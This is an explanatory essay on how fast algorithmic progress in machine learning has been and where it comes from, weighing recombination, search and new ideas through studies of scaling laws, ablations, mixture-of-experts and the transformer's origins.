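# Recombination, Search and New Ideas in Machine-Learning Progress

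## What algorithmic progress is, and three explanations of it

Algorithmic progress in machine learning is improvement in the methods for building an AI system that lets the system reach the same performance with less computation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists it, with computing power and data, as one of three inputs behind the advance of the leading systems. Most people who have measured it think it is fast, but they disagree about how fast it is and where it comes from. Published estimates range from 3 to 60 times less computation each year, according to *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on AI governance. The progress may come mainly from combining and adapting existing techniques, from trying very many changes and keeping the ones that work, or from a few ideas that had no real precedent.

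### Training, loss and scaling laws

A language model is a program with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training sets their values. First, in pretraining, an optimization procedure adjusts the parameters to make the model better at predicting the next token (a word or part of one) in a very large body of text. Then, in post-training, developers adjust the model further, using example answers, human ratings or problems that a computer can grade, so that it follows instructions or works through a problem before answering. Training compute is the amount of arithmetic this all takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Researchers usually estimate pretraining compute as 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The largest runs have probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP.

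Researchers check how well pretraining is going by testing the model on text kept out of the training data. The validation loss is the average penalty on this text, where the penalty is higher the less probability the model gave to the actual next token.

A scaling law is a fitted formula for how the loss falls as resources grow. In the law that Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020, which *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) summarizes, the loss falls as N^(−0.076) with model size N, as D^(−0.095) with dataset size D and as C^(−0.050) with compute C. Ten times the compute therefore lowers the loss by only about 11 percent, and a change in method that lowers the loss by just 5 percent has the same effect as almost tripling the compute. Converting small improvements in loss into compute in this way is a large part of why figures for algorithmic progress look so dramatic.

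### The compute-equivalent gain

The compute-equivalent gain of a new method is how many times more compute the old method needs to match it. If the old method needs 10²¹ FLOP to reach a certain loss and the new one needs 5 × 10²⁰, the gain is 2. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, expresses the same idea in dollars in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. In his example, a gain of 2 lets a developer score 40 percent on a coding test for $5 million instead of $10 million, or 60 percent for $50 million instead of $100 million.

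Many real gains are smaller than that. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes adding one component, the Canon layer, to an 8-billion-parameter version of the Llama model design. The modified model matched the original's best score on MMLU, a broad exam of knowledge and problem solving, with about 30 percent fewer training tokens. That is roughly a 1.4-fold gain, provided the extra layers add little arithmetic per token. In an ablation, researchers instead remove one component, or swap it for its older version, and measure how much more compute the model needs to perform as well.

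The gain from a new method can change with the compute budget, although Amodei's example assumes a constant gain of 2. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, therefore treat the gain as a function f(C) of the compute budget C, where training with the new method on C/f(C) matches training with the old method on C. The gain is scale-invariant if f is the same at small and large budgets, and scale-dependent if f changes, usually upwards. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) reports a recent scale-dependent case, in which a modified architecture has a fitted loss exponent of 0.1168, against 0.1113 for the standard one. This difference implies that the gain rises by about 12 percent with every tenfold increase in compute, and so about doubles over a millionfold increase.

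### How fast it has been

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, made the estimate that most later work starts from. They collected results for about 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, all on the same few collections of text, and started from a scaling law of the form

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where L is the loss, E is the part of it that no model can remove, and A, B, α and β are constants. To bring in algorithmic progress, they replaced N and D with "effective" values that grow exponentially with the publication date. A model from 2020 thus counts as if it were larger, and had seen more text, than a model from 2015 with the same N and D. The growth rate that fits the data best implies that the compute needed for a given loss halved about every eight months, which is close to a factor of 3 a year.

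The estimate by Ho and colleagues is very uncertain. The NeurIPS version of their paper gives a 90 percent interval of about 2 to 22 months per halving, which is equivalent to a gain of 64 to 1.5 times a year. Compounded over nine years, the central rate yields the often-quoted figure of 22,000. The original calculation covers 2014 to 2023, though later papers tend to attach the figure to 2012–2023. Ho and colleagues call it a naive extrapolation, and they did not directly observe a gain of even 10,000 in their data.

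Later estimates are mostly higher, partly because they measure something else. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) replaces the loss with a single capability score derived from 38 benchmarks (standard tests). *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* (Scher, 2025) estimates how quickly the minimum compute needed for a given score falls after a model first reaches it. *The Price of Progress* (2025) infers algorithmic progress from the falling price of running models. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) uses the scores of 809 models on one hard exam to separate the effects of compute, release date and developer. Anson Ho, who worked on both of the Ho papers, reviewed the literature for the research group Epoch AI in *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February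 2026) and gave a best guess that also includes post-training.

| Source | What it measures | Central estimate, per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pretraining, by loss | 3× | 1.5–64× (90%, conference version) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Frontier models, by capability score | 6× | 1–50× |
| Scher | Catching up with a score already reached | 16× or 60×, by method of averaging; overall guess 20× | 2–200× (80%) |
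| *The Price of Progress* | Price of running open models, net of hardware | 3× | none stated |
| Mertens and colleagues | Progress shared by all developers | about 3.5× (7.5× in some 20 months) | none stated |
| Epoch AI (Ho's best guess, 2026) | All training, including better data | 10× | 2–50× (80%) |

The central figures are less reliable than they look in a table. The 2025 paper's 6× depends on how steeply capability rises with compute when the method stays fixed, and Ho and colleagues had only three families of four models each to estimate that slope from. Using the LLaMA 2 family alone gives 4× a year, while using LLaMA 3.1 alone gives 20×. Scher's rates run from about 2× to about 30,000× a year, depending on the score used. Catching up is also easier than leading, because developers can train a small model on the outputs of a large one (distillation), and the usual accounting leaves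 out the compute that went into the large model.

Parker Whitfill's objection goes deeper, because it would survive better data. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that the 2024 model gives every developer in a given year equally good methods. In reality some developers are ahead of others, and they choose how much to train after seeing how good their methods are. In a simplified version where only the amount of data matters, the true relation is

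ln L = ln B − β ln D − β_year (Y − Y₀) − βε

Here Y is the year, Y₀ a reference year, β the benefit of more data, β_year the yearly benefit of better methods, and ε a developer's edge over the average for that year. The rate of algorithmic progress is β_year/β. Nobody observes ε, so the regression omits it, which biases the estimate of β whenever ε and D are correlated. If developers with good methods feel less need for huge datasets, the models with the most data will tend to have worse methods. The regression will then underestimate the benefit of data and overestimate algorithmic progress. If the best developers also have the most data, it will underestimate progress instead. In Whitfill's simulations, true progress of 45 percent a year was estimated as 93 percent in a case of the first kind and 16.5 percent in a case of the second.

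One clue about which case holds is that controlled experiments put β at about 0.37, while the 2024 regression put it at about 0.04. On a first pass, this means the regression overstates the logarithmic growth rate of progress about ninefold. A rate of 3× a year would shrink to 3^(1/9), or about 1.1×, and compute needs would halve about every six years instead of every eight months. Whitfill cautions that the two values of β could differ for many other reasons, and the 2024 paper attributes the difference to the size of the models in its dataset. Ho has conceded that the rebuttal is potentially devastating.

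The premise of the objection looks right. Mertens and colleagues find that some developers get up to 61 times more out of their compute than small developers. Even after they allow for developer and date, models at the 90th percentile are 41 times as efficient as models at the 10th. They still find shared progress of several times a year, although the remaining differences within each developer could bias that figure too. But the full ninefold correction is hard to reconcile with direct comparisons. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, took about as much training compute as GPT-3, from 2020, and does far better on MMLU. Ho estimates from this comparison, in an essay for Epoch AI, that progress was 2 to 5 times a year, whereas a rate of 1.1× a year would have yielded less than a doubling over the whole period. Distillation and data aimed at the test may have inflated the newer model's score. Progress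 of several times a year remains a reasonable reading of the evidence, but any single number is a guess.

### Recombination, search and new ideas

These rates don't show where the gains come from. One possible source is recombination, which means making an advance by joining, moving or adapting existing techniques. *CHIMERA* (Sternlicht and Hope, 2025), which mined AI papers for examples, calls it a hallmark of human innovation. The idea is old in economics, and *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) takes it from Martin Weitzman's 1998 work.

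The search explanation attributes algorithmic progress mainly to trial and error. Researchers try many changes and most of them fail, so progress depends on how many experiments they can run and how large those experiments are. A commenter under *Algorithmic Improvement Is Probably Faster Than Scaling Now* takes a strong form of this view, arguing that if computing had stayed expensive, most of the clever algorithms would never have appeared, however clever the researchers, because the trial and error behind each paper's neat story would not have happened.

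Another explanation is that a few new ideas produced most of the progress. A new idea here means an advance whose decisive part was not available in earlier work, even if everything else about it was borrowed.

If rare ideas drive progress, a handful of advances should account for most of the total, whereas search should produce many small gains and a few lucky large ones. Amodei reports that leading companies regularly find gains of about 1.2×, sometimes find gains of about 2×, and very occasionally find gains of about 10×. Because gains compound, they should be compared by their logarithms, so one gain of 10× equals about thirteen gains of 1.2×. Whether the large gains account for most of the total therefore depends on how rare they are, and "very occasionally" is too vague to settle that. Recombination fits either pattern, since a single lucky combination can produce a large gain.

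A second test is whether gains multiply when researchers combine them. Ten unrelated improvements of 1.2× should give about 6× together, which is what we would expect if search keeps finding separate faults to fix. If several of the improvements fix the same fault, the total will be lower. Under recombination, multiplying the individual gains can give an estimate that is too high or too low, because a part may do little alone but a lot when combined with the right other parts. A new idea can make older improvements worthless by replacing the thing they improved.

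Whether an advance's gain grows with compute also matters. Small changes that researchers pick out in small experiments should give gains that stay roughly constant or fade as compute grows. Alex Paino, who helped pretrain OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has said that many innovations look good at small scale but not at large scale. A change that makes the scaling law steeper is a more natural result of a deep idea, and Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the gain they can account for up to 2023 to two scale-dependent changes. But a steeper slope doesn't show where an advance came from, since a new arrangement of known parts could also produce one. Scale-dependent gains also make yearly rates of progress harder to interpret. Training compute for the largest models grows about fivefold a year, so an old scale-dependent idea adds to measured progress every year even if nobody invents anything new.

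The remaining test, where the parts came from, is the most direct and also the easiest to skew. *The Ramon Llull's Thinking Machine for Automated Ideation* (2025) reports that a language model, working from titles, could split 99.5 percent of 7,483 machine-learning papers into a theme, a domain and a method from lists of existing ones. Almost any title can be split this way, whatever the paper contains, so a near-perfect score is weak evidence that almost all research is recombination. A stricter test would first use ablations to find the part that produces the gain, then check whether that part existed before. There is some reason to think the distinction between recombination and new ideas is real. *Can Recombination Displace Dominant Scientific Ideas* (2025) finds that, across 41 million papers from all of science, those drawing on a wider span of knowledge tend to be less disruptive,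 meaning less likely to displace earlier ideas.

The explanations can also be true together. Recombination describes where candidates come from, and search describes how researchers select among them. Suppose an engineer takes ten published activation functions and eight published normalization methods, trains a small model with each of the eighty pairs and keeps the best. Recombination and search each fully describe that advance. *The Variance Paradox* (2025) reports a line of work that describes innovation as a search through a space of combinations. New ideas also occur together with recombination and search. *Sci-Reasoning* (2026) sorts AI papers by the patterns of thinking behind them. The most common pairing, with 318 cases, is a reframed problem plus a new basic component, compared with 233 cases of importing a technique and adapting it. It is therefore useful to ask how much of an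 advance's gain each explanation accounts for.

Which explanation is right affects how far AI systems could take over AI research. If progress is mainly search over known parts, agents that run experiments around the clock could do most of the work, limited by the compute available for those experiments. If progress depends on rare new ideas, the decisive step would be left to whoever can supply them. And if the largest gains grow with scale, then, as *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) argues, even a leap in the quality of algorithms helps only as developers build up the training compute to use it, which would lower the returns to research effort alone.

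## Language-model training from 2012 to 2023: two gains that grow with compute

The estimate of a 22,000-fold gain comes from a statistical trend, which doesn't identify the inventions behind it. Gundlach and colleagues tried to reconstruct the figure from individual improvements. They measured the gains from well-known improvements of the period in small language models, and used estimates from other papers for those they couldn't test. At small scale, the total gain was less than 100-fold. They got closer to 22,000 only by estimating the gains from two changes at 2023 levels of compute, because those gains grow with compute.

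The first gain came from the switch from LSTMs to transformers. An LSTM (long short-term memory network) processes text one token at a time and keeps a running summary of what came before. A transformer uses a mechanism called attention, which lets each token draw directly on all the earlier tokens in its context window. The second gain came from a corrected rule for dividing a compute budget between a bigger model and more training data.

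The first version of the paper, which appeared in 2025, put the total gain at 6,930. The revised version puts it at about 3,360, because the estimate for the transformer fell from 725 to 352. Gundlach and colleagues' abstract for the 2026 ICML conference still gives the older total, and secondary accounts also quote the older figures.

### What the small improvements are worth

For the ablations, Gundlach and colleagues trained a "modern" transformer with 3.6 million parameters on C4, a public collection of web text. They then reverted one component at a time, retuning the learning rate (the size of each adjustment during training) for each variant. They compared the variants at a loss of 5.3, the lowest that all of them could reach. A model with that loss is weak, and its predictions are about as uncertain as a choice among 200 equally likely tokens.

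| Component | Newer version | Older version | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position of normalization (rescaling the values inside the network) | Before each sublayer | After each sublayer | 1.87× |
| Optimizer | AdamW | Stochastic gradient descent, well tuned | 1.67× |
| Position encoding (how the model represents word order) | Rotary | Sinusoidal | 1.44× |
| Activation function (the nonlinear step in a layer) | SwiGLU | GELU | 1.17× |
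| Type of normalization | RMSNorm | Layer norm | 1.09× |
| Learning-rate schedule | Cosine decay | Earlier schedules | under 1.05× |

The gains are uneven and small, smaller than the literature would suggest. Gundlach and colleagues find that papers proposing an improvement report much larger gains than later papers that use it as a baseline. The optimizer result shows how this can happen. Stochastic gradient descent does very badly on transformers when each update averages over more than 128 examples, but with 64 examples and high momentum it comes within a factor of 1.67 of AdamW. A researcher who compared AdamW with poorly tuned stochastic gradient descent would have found a much larger gain.

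The table probably understates the value of some of these components. The test models process only 128 tokens at a time, while rotary encoding was partly meant for long texts. RMSNorm and the newer schedules make training more stable, which matters most in large, expensive runs and hardly shows up in a count of FLOP at 3.6 million parameters.

### Why the separate gains do not multiply

Gundlach and colleagues also built a "retro" transformer, close to the original 2017 design, by reverting the activation function, normalization, position encoding and schedule together. If the separate gains multiplied, the modern version would be 3.55 times as efficient as the retro one, but the measured figure was 1.33. For the whole step from an LSTM to the modern transformer, the predicted gain was 21.7 times and the measured gain was 7.9 times.

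The second comparison adds less than it seems to. Its prediction includes the step from the LSTM to the retro transformer as a single measured gain of about sixfold, so the shortfall, a factor of about 2.7 in both comparisons, comes from the same four components each time.

The paper explains this by analogy with cars. A Model T engine might perform far worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T, because the parts around it don't fit it. Someone who swapped Model T parts into the modern car one at a time and multiplied the losses in performance would overestimate how much cars had improved.

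Ablations overestimate the total gain when improvements depend on one another, and underestimate it when improvements fix the same fault. Suppose two parts do nothing alone but double efficiency together. Removing either one loses the whole doubling, so multiplying the two ablation results gives a fourfold gain when the real one is twofold. If instead either part alone would fix the same fault and double efficiency, removing one loses nothing, because the other still fixes it, and the ablations show no gain. Ablations of the modern transformer overestimated the total, so its parts seem to depend on one another more than they duplicate one another.

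If so, recombination is harder than picking from a list of published gains. A component's value depends on the rest of the design, and a good one may look useless when a researcher adds it to an older design. Its value also depends on the architecture. Adam, the optimizer from which AdamW derives, helps transformers, yet most of the best LSTMs used plain gradient descent or another optimizer, RMSProp. Recombination of this sort therefore needs search, because researchers have to try combinations to find out which ones work.

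The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. The figures of 1.33 and 7.9 come from curves fitted across many model sizes. When Gundlach and colleagues use individual training curves, which seem to be the basis of the single-component gains, the modern transformer is 2.7 times as efficient as the retro one, modestly below the predicted 3.55, and 5.9 times as efficient as the LSTM.

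### The scaling runs

To test whether any of these gains change with compute, Gundlach and colleagues trained the LSTM, the retro transformer and the modern transformer at eight widths each. The transformers had 1.6 to 29 million parameters, and the LSTMs had 1.6 to 11.2 million. Every model trained on 40 tokens per parameter, about twice the usual recommendation, so that no run would stop before its most efficient point. They tuned the learning rate at four or more sizes, fitted a trend to the best values, and used it to set the rate at every size. All three designs got the same amount of tuning.

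They then plotted loss against compute for all the runs of one design and kept only the lowest loss reached with each amount of compute. They subtracted 1.9, their estimate of the loss that no model can remove, from each of these values. They fitted a power law to the remainder, called the reducible loss, using only points above 10¹⁶ FLOP. On logarithmic axes, a power law is a straight line whose slope is the scaling exponent.

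The lines for the retro and modern transformers are nearly parallel, so the modern one saves roughly the same factor of compute at every budget tested. Using Adam instead of gradient descent also makes little difference to the slope. The LSTM's line is clearly shallower than the transformer's, so the LSTM falls further behind as compute increases.

### How different slopes make a gain grow

Suppose the reducible loss is aC^(−α) for the old method and bC^(−β) for the new one. The old method trains with compute C, and the new method needs some smaller amount C′ to reach the same loss:

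bC′^(−β) = aC^(−α)

Solving for C′ gives C′ = (b/a)^(1/β) C^(α/β). The compute-equivalent gain is C divided by C′:

f(C) = (a/b)^(1/β) C^(1−α/β)

If α equals β, the exponent on C is zero and the gain is the constant (a/b)^(1/β), which is the case of parallel lines. If β is larger than α, the exponent is positive and the gain rises without limit as C grows, even though neither method changes.

In the fitted curves, the LSTM's exponent is about three quarters of the transformer's, so the gain grows as the fourth root of the LSTM's compute, or the cube root of the transformer's. Each tenfold increase in the transformer's compute slightly more than doubles the gain. A transformer trained with about 10¹⁵ FLOP reaches a loss of 5.3, where the gain from an LSTM to a retro transformer is about 6. Increasing the transformer's compute ten-million-fold, to 10²² FLOP, multiplies the gain by about 215,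 to roughly 1,300.

A likely cause is the use of context. According to *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, Kaplan and colleagues found in their 2020 work on scaling laws that transformers scale better than LSTMs because they use long stretches of text effectively.

### From Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's

Training compute (C) is roughly 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, so a developer with a fixed amount of compute must choose between a larger model and more text. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most of any increase in compute into the model. Under their rule N grows as C^0.73, so a developer with ten times the compute would train a model about 5.4 times as large on 1.9 times as much text. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that N and D should grow equally, by about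 3.2 times each for the same increase in compute. Their rule is called Chinchilla, after the model they trained with it. Later researchers traced the error in the older rule to its small test models, its omission of the parameters that turn tokens into vectors, and its use of a fixed-length warm-up period at the start of each run.

Gundlach and colleagues calculated this gain rather than measuring it. They assumed that loss follows the Chinchilla formula, in which one term shrinks as N grows and another shrinks as D grows. They then worked out the loss a developer would get by following Kaplan's rule, and how much less compute would be needed to reach the same loss with the best split.

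According to Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, the two rules prescribe almost the same model at a budget of around 10²⁰ FLOP, where the gain is close to 1. Above that budget, models built on Kaplan's rule become increasingly large relative to their training data, and the data term of the loss hardly falls. The gain reaches 3.7 at the 2023 budget and stays below 10 over most of the range from 10¹⁶ to 10²⁴ FLOP. This fits well with an earlier estimate by Ho and colleagues that the Chinchilla rule was equivalent to 8 to 16 months of progress, or a factor of 2 to 4 if the compute needed halves every eight months.

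The Chinchilla rule came from measuring more carefully across larger models, without a new component or a combination of techniques. It is better evidence for the search explanation than the transformer is, and specifically for the value of large experiments, since small ones had helped produce the earlier, incorrect rule. The transformer was easier to spot because even at 10¹⁵ FLOP its sixfold gain is more than three times the largest gain in the ablations.

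### The total for 2023

The accounting uses 1.3 × 10²² FLOP as the typical budget for a notable model in 2023. This figure comes from a trend line and is far below the compute used in the largest runs of the time.

| Change | Gain at the 2023 budget | Share of the log gain |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer, scaled by Kaplan's rule | 352× | 72% |
| Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's | 3.7× | 16% |
| Everything else | 2.6× | 12% |
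| Total | about 3,360× | 100% |

The first two rows make up 88 percent of the log gain. The 2.6 in the third row appears to be the 1.33 measured for the four reverted components, multiplied by 2 for mixture-of-experts, an architecture that Gundlach and colleagues did not test. If so, the four components account for less than 4 percent of the log gain.

The total gain depends on whether the 1.3 × 10²² FLOP is the transformer's budget or the LSTM's. If it is the transformer's, the rounded fits give a gain of about 1,400 from the LSTM to the retro transformer, close to the product of 352 and 3.7. If it is the LSTM's, as the definition of f(C) suggests, the same fits give about 230, and the total drops to around 600. So the published figure is best read as how much more compute an LSTM would have needed to match a 2023 transformer. The two large changes account for most of the gain in both cases.

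This is much more concentrated than the original regression suggested. In their March 2024 preprint, Ho and colleagues credit the transformer with about a sevenfold gain, or 20 percent of the log total, though Gundlach and colleagues quote a 60-fold gain from the same work. Ho and colleagues also noticed that progress did not clearly slow after the transformer arrived. That would be odd if one invention had supplied most of the total in 2017, but less odd if the invention was worth more each year as budgets rose. In a regression where progress depends on the date, that growth will look like a steady stream of new methods.

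### Progress relative to what

The yearly rate of progress therefore depends on the old method chosen for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a developer who builds the same modern transformer with mixture-of-experts every year, changing only the training compute, which grows at its historical rate of 4.2 times a year. The efficiency of these models relative to LSTMs grows by 63 percent a year, close to what the cube-root relation predicts. Their efficiency relative to dense transformers, which have no experts, stays constant at a factor of two.

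Both rates are correct, but they measure different things. An LSTM would need more and more extra compute to keep up. But nobody in the example has invented anything, so the 63 percent doesn't measure how fast researchers are finding better methods, or how fast they would find them if compute stopped growing. The zero depends on the assumption that mixture-of-experts gives a factor-of-2 gain at every scale.

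### How well the result holds up

The gain is extrapolated far beyond the scaling runs. The largest transformer in those runs used about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP by the usual 6ND formula, so its curve must be extended almost five orders of magnitude to reach the 2023 budget. The LSTM's curve must be extended further, from about 10¹⁷ FLOP or less to nearly 2 × 10²⁵, because an LSTM would need about 1,300 times as much compute to match a 2023 transformer. Over such distances, a 7 percent error in the LSTM's exponent changes the final gain by a factor of three or more. The revision that cut the transformer's gain from 725 to 352 is a fair indication of how uncertain the number is. An LSTM might also stop improving at some point, in which case the gain would have no finite value.

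Other evidence supports the claim that the transformer's gain grows with compute more than it supports the estimated size of that gain. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate by Sanderson and colleagues of a 20- to 50-fold gain at around 10¹⁹ FLOP. This is well above the sixfold gain at 10¹⁵ FLOP, but below the more than 100-fold gain that the fitted curves imply at 10¹⁹. Droppo and Elibol found in 2021 that transformers also have a steeper slope than LSTMs in speech models. However, Bansal and colleagues found that translation models benefited similarly from more data whether they used transformers throughout or mixed them with LSTMs.

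The LSTM may also have been a weak baseline. Gundlach and colleagues took its settings mainly from a 2017 study of models with about 10 million parameters and kept it to a single layer at every size, although the best number of layers seems to rise slowly as LSTMs grow. They did improve it where they could. Removing dropout, a technique that guards against memorizing small datasets, cut the loss of one small LSTM from 6.5 to 5.9. But researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers, and almost nobody did the same for LSTMs. Better tuning at large sizes could make the LSTM's curve steeper and shrink the gain considerably. The short training texts, however, understate the gain, since 128 tokens give a transformer little context to exploit.

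A comparison in FLOP also leaves out the transformer's better fit with modern chips. During training, a transformer can process all of a text's tokens at once, while an LSTM has to process them in order. Ho and colleagues suggest that their figure may understate the transformer's importance if the architecture made it easier to use large amounts of compute.

That leaves a factor of about 6.5 between 3,360 and 22,000. Better data could explain some of it, as could better ways of splitting text into tokens, since one study found that an inefficient tokenizer raised training costs by 68 percent. Gundlach and colleagues take from the literature a factor of 3 for data and 1.6 for tokenizers. Accounting for both leaves a factor of about 1.4.

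Closing the gap would prove little, though, because the target is so uncertain. The preprint by Ho and colleagues gives a 95 percent interval of about 5 to 14 months per halving, narrower than the interval in the conference version. Over nine years, even this narrower interval allows totals from about 200, with a halving every 14 months, to about 3 million, with one every 5 months. A total of 3,360 implies a halving about every nine months, which is well inside that range. The case for scale dependence has to rest on the different slopes in the training runs, which support it fairly well, but the case for the specific figure of 352 is weak.

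### Mixture-of-experts

The fixed factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts is the assumption most likely to be wrong. This architecture replaces one large layer with many parallel subnetworks, called experts, and a small router sends each token to a few of them. The model can then have many more parameters without doing much more arithmetic per token. Gundlach and colleagues chose 2 after reading several comparisons, most of which found gains of twofold or less. Forethought argues that they underestimated both the size of the gain and its growth with compute.

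*Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts* (Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues, 2024) gives the largest estimate. They ran over 100 experiments with models of up to 3.7 billion parameters, varying the sizes of the experts, the model and the dataset. Their fitted law implies a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰ FLOP and a gain of over 40-fold beyond 10²⁵. The second figure is again a very long extrapolation.

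Krajewski and colleagues also suggest why Clark and colleagues (2022) had instead found that the advantage of experts disappears in large models. Clark and colleagues trained every model on the same 130 billion tokens, so their larger models had too little data. In the newer fits, loss falls faster with extra data for mixture-of-experts models than for dense ones (an exponent of 0.147 against 0.127) but slightly more slowly with extra parameters. An experiment that holds the data fixed therefore measures only the effect of extra parameters, which slightly favours dense models. Ludziejewski, Pióro and colleagues (2025), in *Joint MoE Scaling Laws*, varied both data and parameters across more than 280 runs and likewise found savings that rise with the size of the model and the number of experts.

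Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Greater Leverage*, came closest to a direct test at the relevant compute budgets. From over 300 training runs, they derived a law in which the gain rises with compute and with the share of experts left idle for each token. It predicts a gain of more than 7 at 10²² FLOP. They then trained a mixture-of-experts model with 17.5 billion parameters, 0.85 billion of them active per token, and a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters on the same trillion tokens. The mixture-of-experts model matched the dense model with less than a seventh of the compute. This comparison somewhat overstates the gain, because the dense model was trained on about 164 tokens per parameter, compared with roughly 20 under Chinchilla's rule. A larger dense model trained on less data would have performed better for the same compute.

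Not everyone agrees that the slope changes. The theoretical analysis in *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) identifies conditions under which extra experts mainly change the constant in the scaling law rather than the exponent. Counting only FLOP also overstates the architecture's advantage, because sending tokens to many experts takes time and memory that the count misses. In *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal*, Sarkar, Tang and Zha (2026) find that at a fixed FLOP budget, loss falls as more parameters sit idle for each token, right up to the limit of their data. When they instead fixed the hardware at four server nodes for five days, a design with fewer idle parameters did better.

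If the gain were 7 instead of 2, the total for 2023 would rise to about 12,000. The share from the transformer and Chinchilla would fall from 88 percent to 76 percent, while the share from all changes whose gains grow with compute would rise to 97 percent. A gain of 7 may be too high for 2023, since Gundlach and colleagues note that the better recipes for scaling experts came after the period they studied. Still, the claim that large gains grow with compute seems better supported than the claim that exactly two changes produced nearly all the progress.

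Newer work also weakens the link between a steeper slope and a new idea. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* tests transformers that become deeper during training, after tuning each design separately at each scale. The best is 1.55 times as efficient as a standard transformer at 10²⁰ FLOP and 1.8 times as efficient at 1.2 × 10²¹. The larger figure comes from a run with eight times the compute of any run used to fit the scaling curve, and its result matched the curve's prediction. A much simpler change in the same study rescales the signal between blocks of layers and adds back the output of the early layers. It makes the transformer 1.25 times as efficient at 10²⁰ FLOP, and this gain also grows with compute. Other models already used both techniques, so recombination alone can produce a gain that grows with scale. The transformer's steep slope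 therefore doesn't show where its decisive part came from.

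## Where the parts of the transformer and of reasoning models came from

Most of the transformer's parts were in use before Google researchers published the design in *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017). They built it for machine translation and cited an earlier source for almost every component.

| Part | What it does | Earlier use |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder and decoder | One network reads the source sentence, another writes the translation | Machine translation, 2014 |
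| Attention | Lets the decoder draw on whichever source words matter for the next word | Machine translation, 2014 |
| Self-attention | Lets each word in a text draw on other words in the same text | Models for reading and summarizing, 2016–2017 |
| Residual connection | Adds a layer's input to its output, so the layer only has to learn a correction | Image recognition, 2016 |
| Layer normalization | Rescales the values inside the network, which keeps training stable | General technique, 2016 |
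| Position encoding | Marks where each word stands, which attention alone ignores | Convolutional translation models, 2017 |
| Adam | Adapts the size of each parameter's adjustments to its recent gradients | General technique, 2015 |
| Dropout | Switches off random values during training to discourage memorization | General technique, 2014 |

Attention was introduced to fix a suspected weakness in neural machine translation. In the systems of the time, the encoder compressed the whole source sentence into a fixed-length list of numbers, and the decoder worked from that list. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, suspected that the fixed length was a bottleneck, so they let the decoder search the source sentence again before writing each word, giving more weight to the relevant parts. Their system did about as well on English-to-French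 translation as the best phrase-based system, which used the older statistical approach.

Self-attention applies the same weighting within a single text. *Long Short-Term Memory-Networks for Machine Reading* (2016) put it inside an LSTM, so the network could use stored representations of individual earlier words. The model matched or beat the best existing systems on three tasks. In nearly all such models, attention assisted a recurrent network, which processes words in order, as an LSTM does. Vaswani and colleagues cite a 2016 exception by Parikh, Täckström, Das and Uszkoreit. Jakob Uszkoreit also co-wrote the transformer paper, and a footnote there credits him with proposing to replace recurrence with self-attention.

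### What the 2017 paper added and removed

The transformer turns each token into three vectors: a query, a key and a value. It scores how relevant one token is to another by taking the dot product of the first token's query and the second token's key. The softmax function converts the scores into weights that sum to 1, and the output is the weighted sum of the values:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d_k)V

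Attention based on dot products already existed, and Vaswani and colleagues added the division by √d_k, where d_k is the number of entries in a key vector. If the entries of the query and key vectors are independent with variance 1, their dot product has variance d_k. When d_k is 64, a typical dot product is around 8 in size. Values that large can put almost all the weight on one token and make the gradients very small. Dividing by √64 reduces the typical size to about 1.

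Multi-head attention was a bigger addition. The model runs eight smaller attention operations, called heads, in parallel, each on its own learned 64-number projection of the 512-number vectors, and joins the results. This takes about as much computation as one full-sized operation, but different heads can capture different relations between words, which a single head would average together.

The transformer's main change was to remove recurrence. Recurrence forces a chip to process words one at a time, and a signal between distant words has to pass through every word between them. A self-attention layer connects all pairs of words in one step. Other researchers had already replaced recurrence with convolutions, which combine neighbouring words, but in those models the number of operations needed to relate two words grew with the distance between them.

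The paper's ablations give some idea of how much the parts contributed. They use BLEU, a score out of 100 for overlap with human translations, and the base model scored 25.8. Using one attention head instead of eight lowered the score by 0.9 points. Removing dropout lowered it by 1.2, so on this test dropout, a borrowed part, mattered slightly more than multiple heads, the main new one. Replacing the paper's wave-based position encoding with the earlier learned kind lowered it by only 0.1. No ablation tested a version with recurrence, and later comparisons with LSTMs changed too many other things to isolate the effect of removing it.

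A lack of compute doesn't explain why the transformer hadn't appeared earlier. The base model trained in 12 hours on one machine with eight graphics chips. It scored 27.3 on the main English-to-German test, against 26.4 for the best earlier system, a group of models that took about 23 times as much compute to train. The project did involve plenty of search, and the paper's footnote credits Niki Parmar with designing, tuning and evaluating "countless model variants". But the decisive step seems to have been a new combination of known parts and a bet that self-attention would be enough without recurrence or convolution. Later training runs with much more compute showed how useful the combination was.

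### Mixture-of-experts

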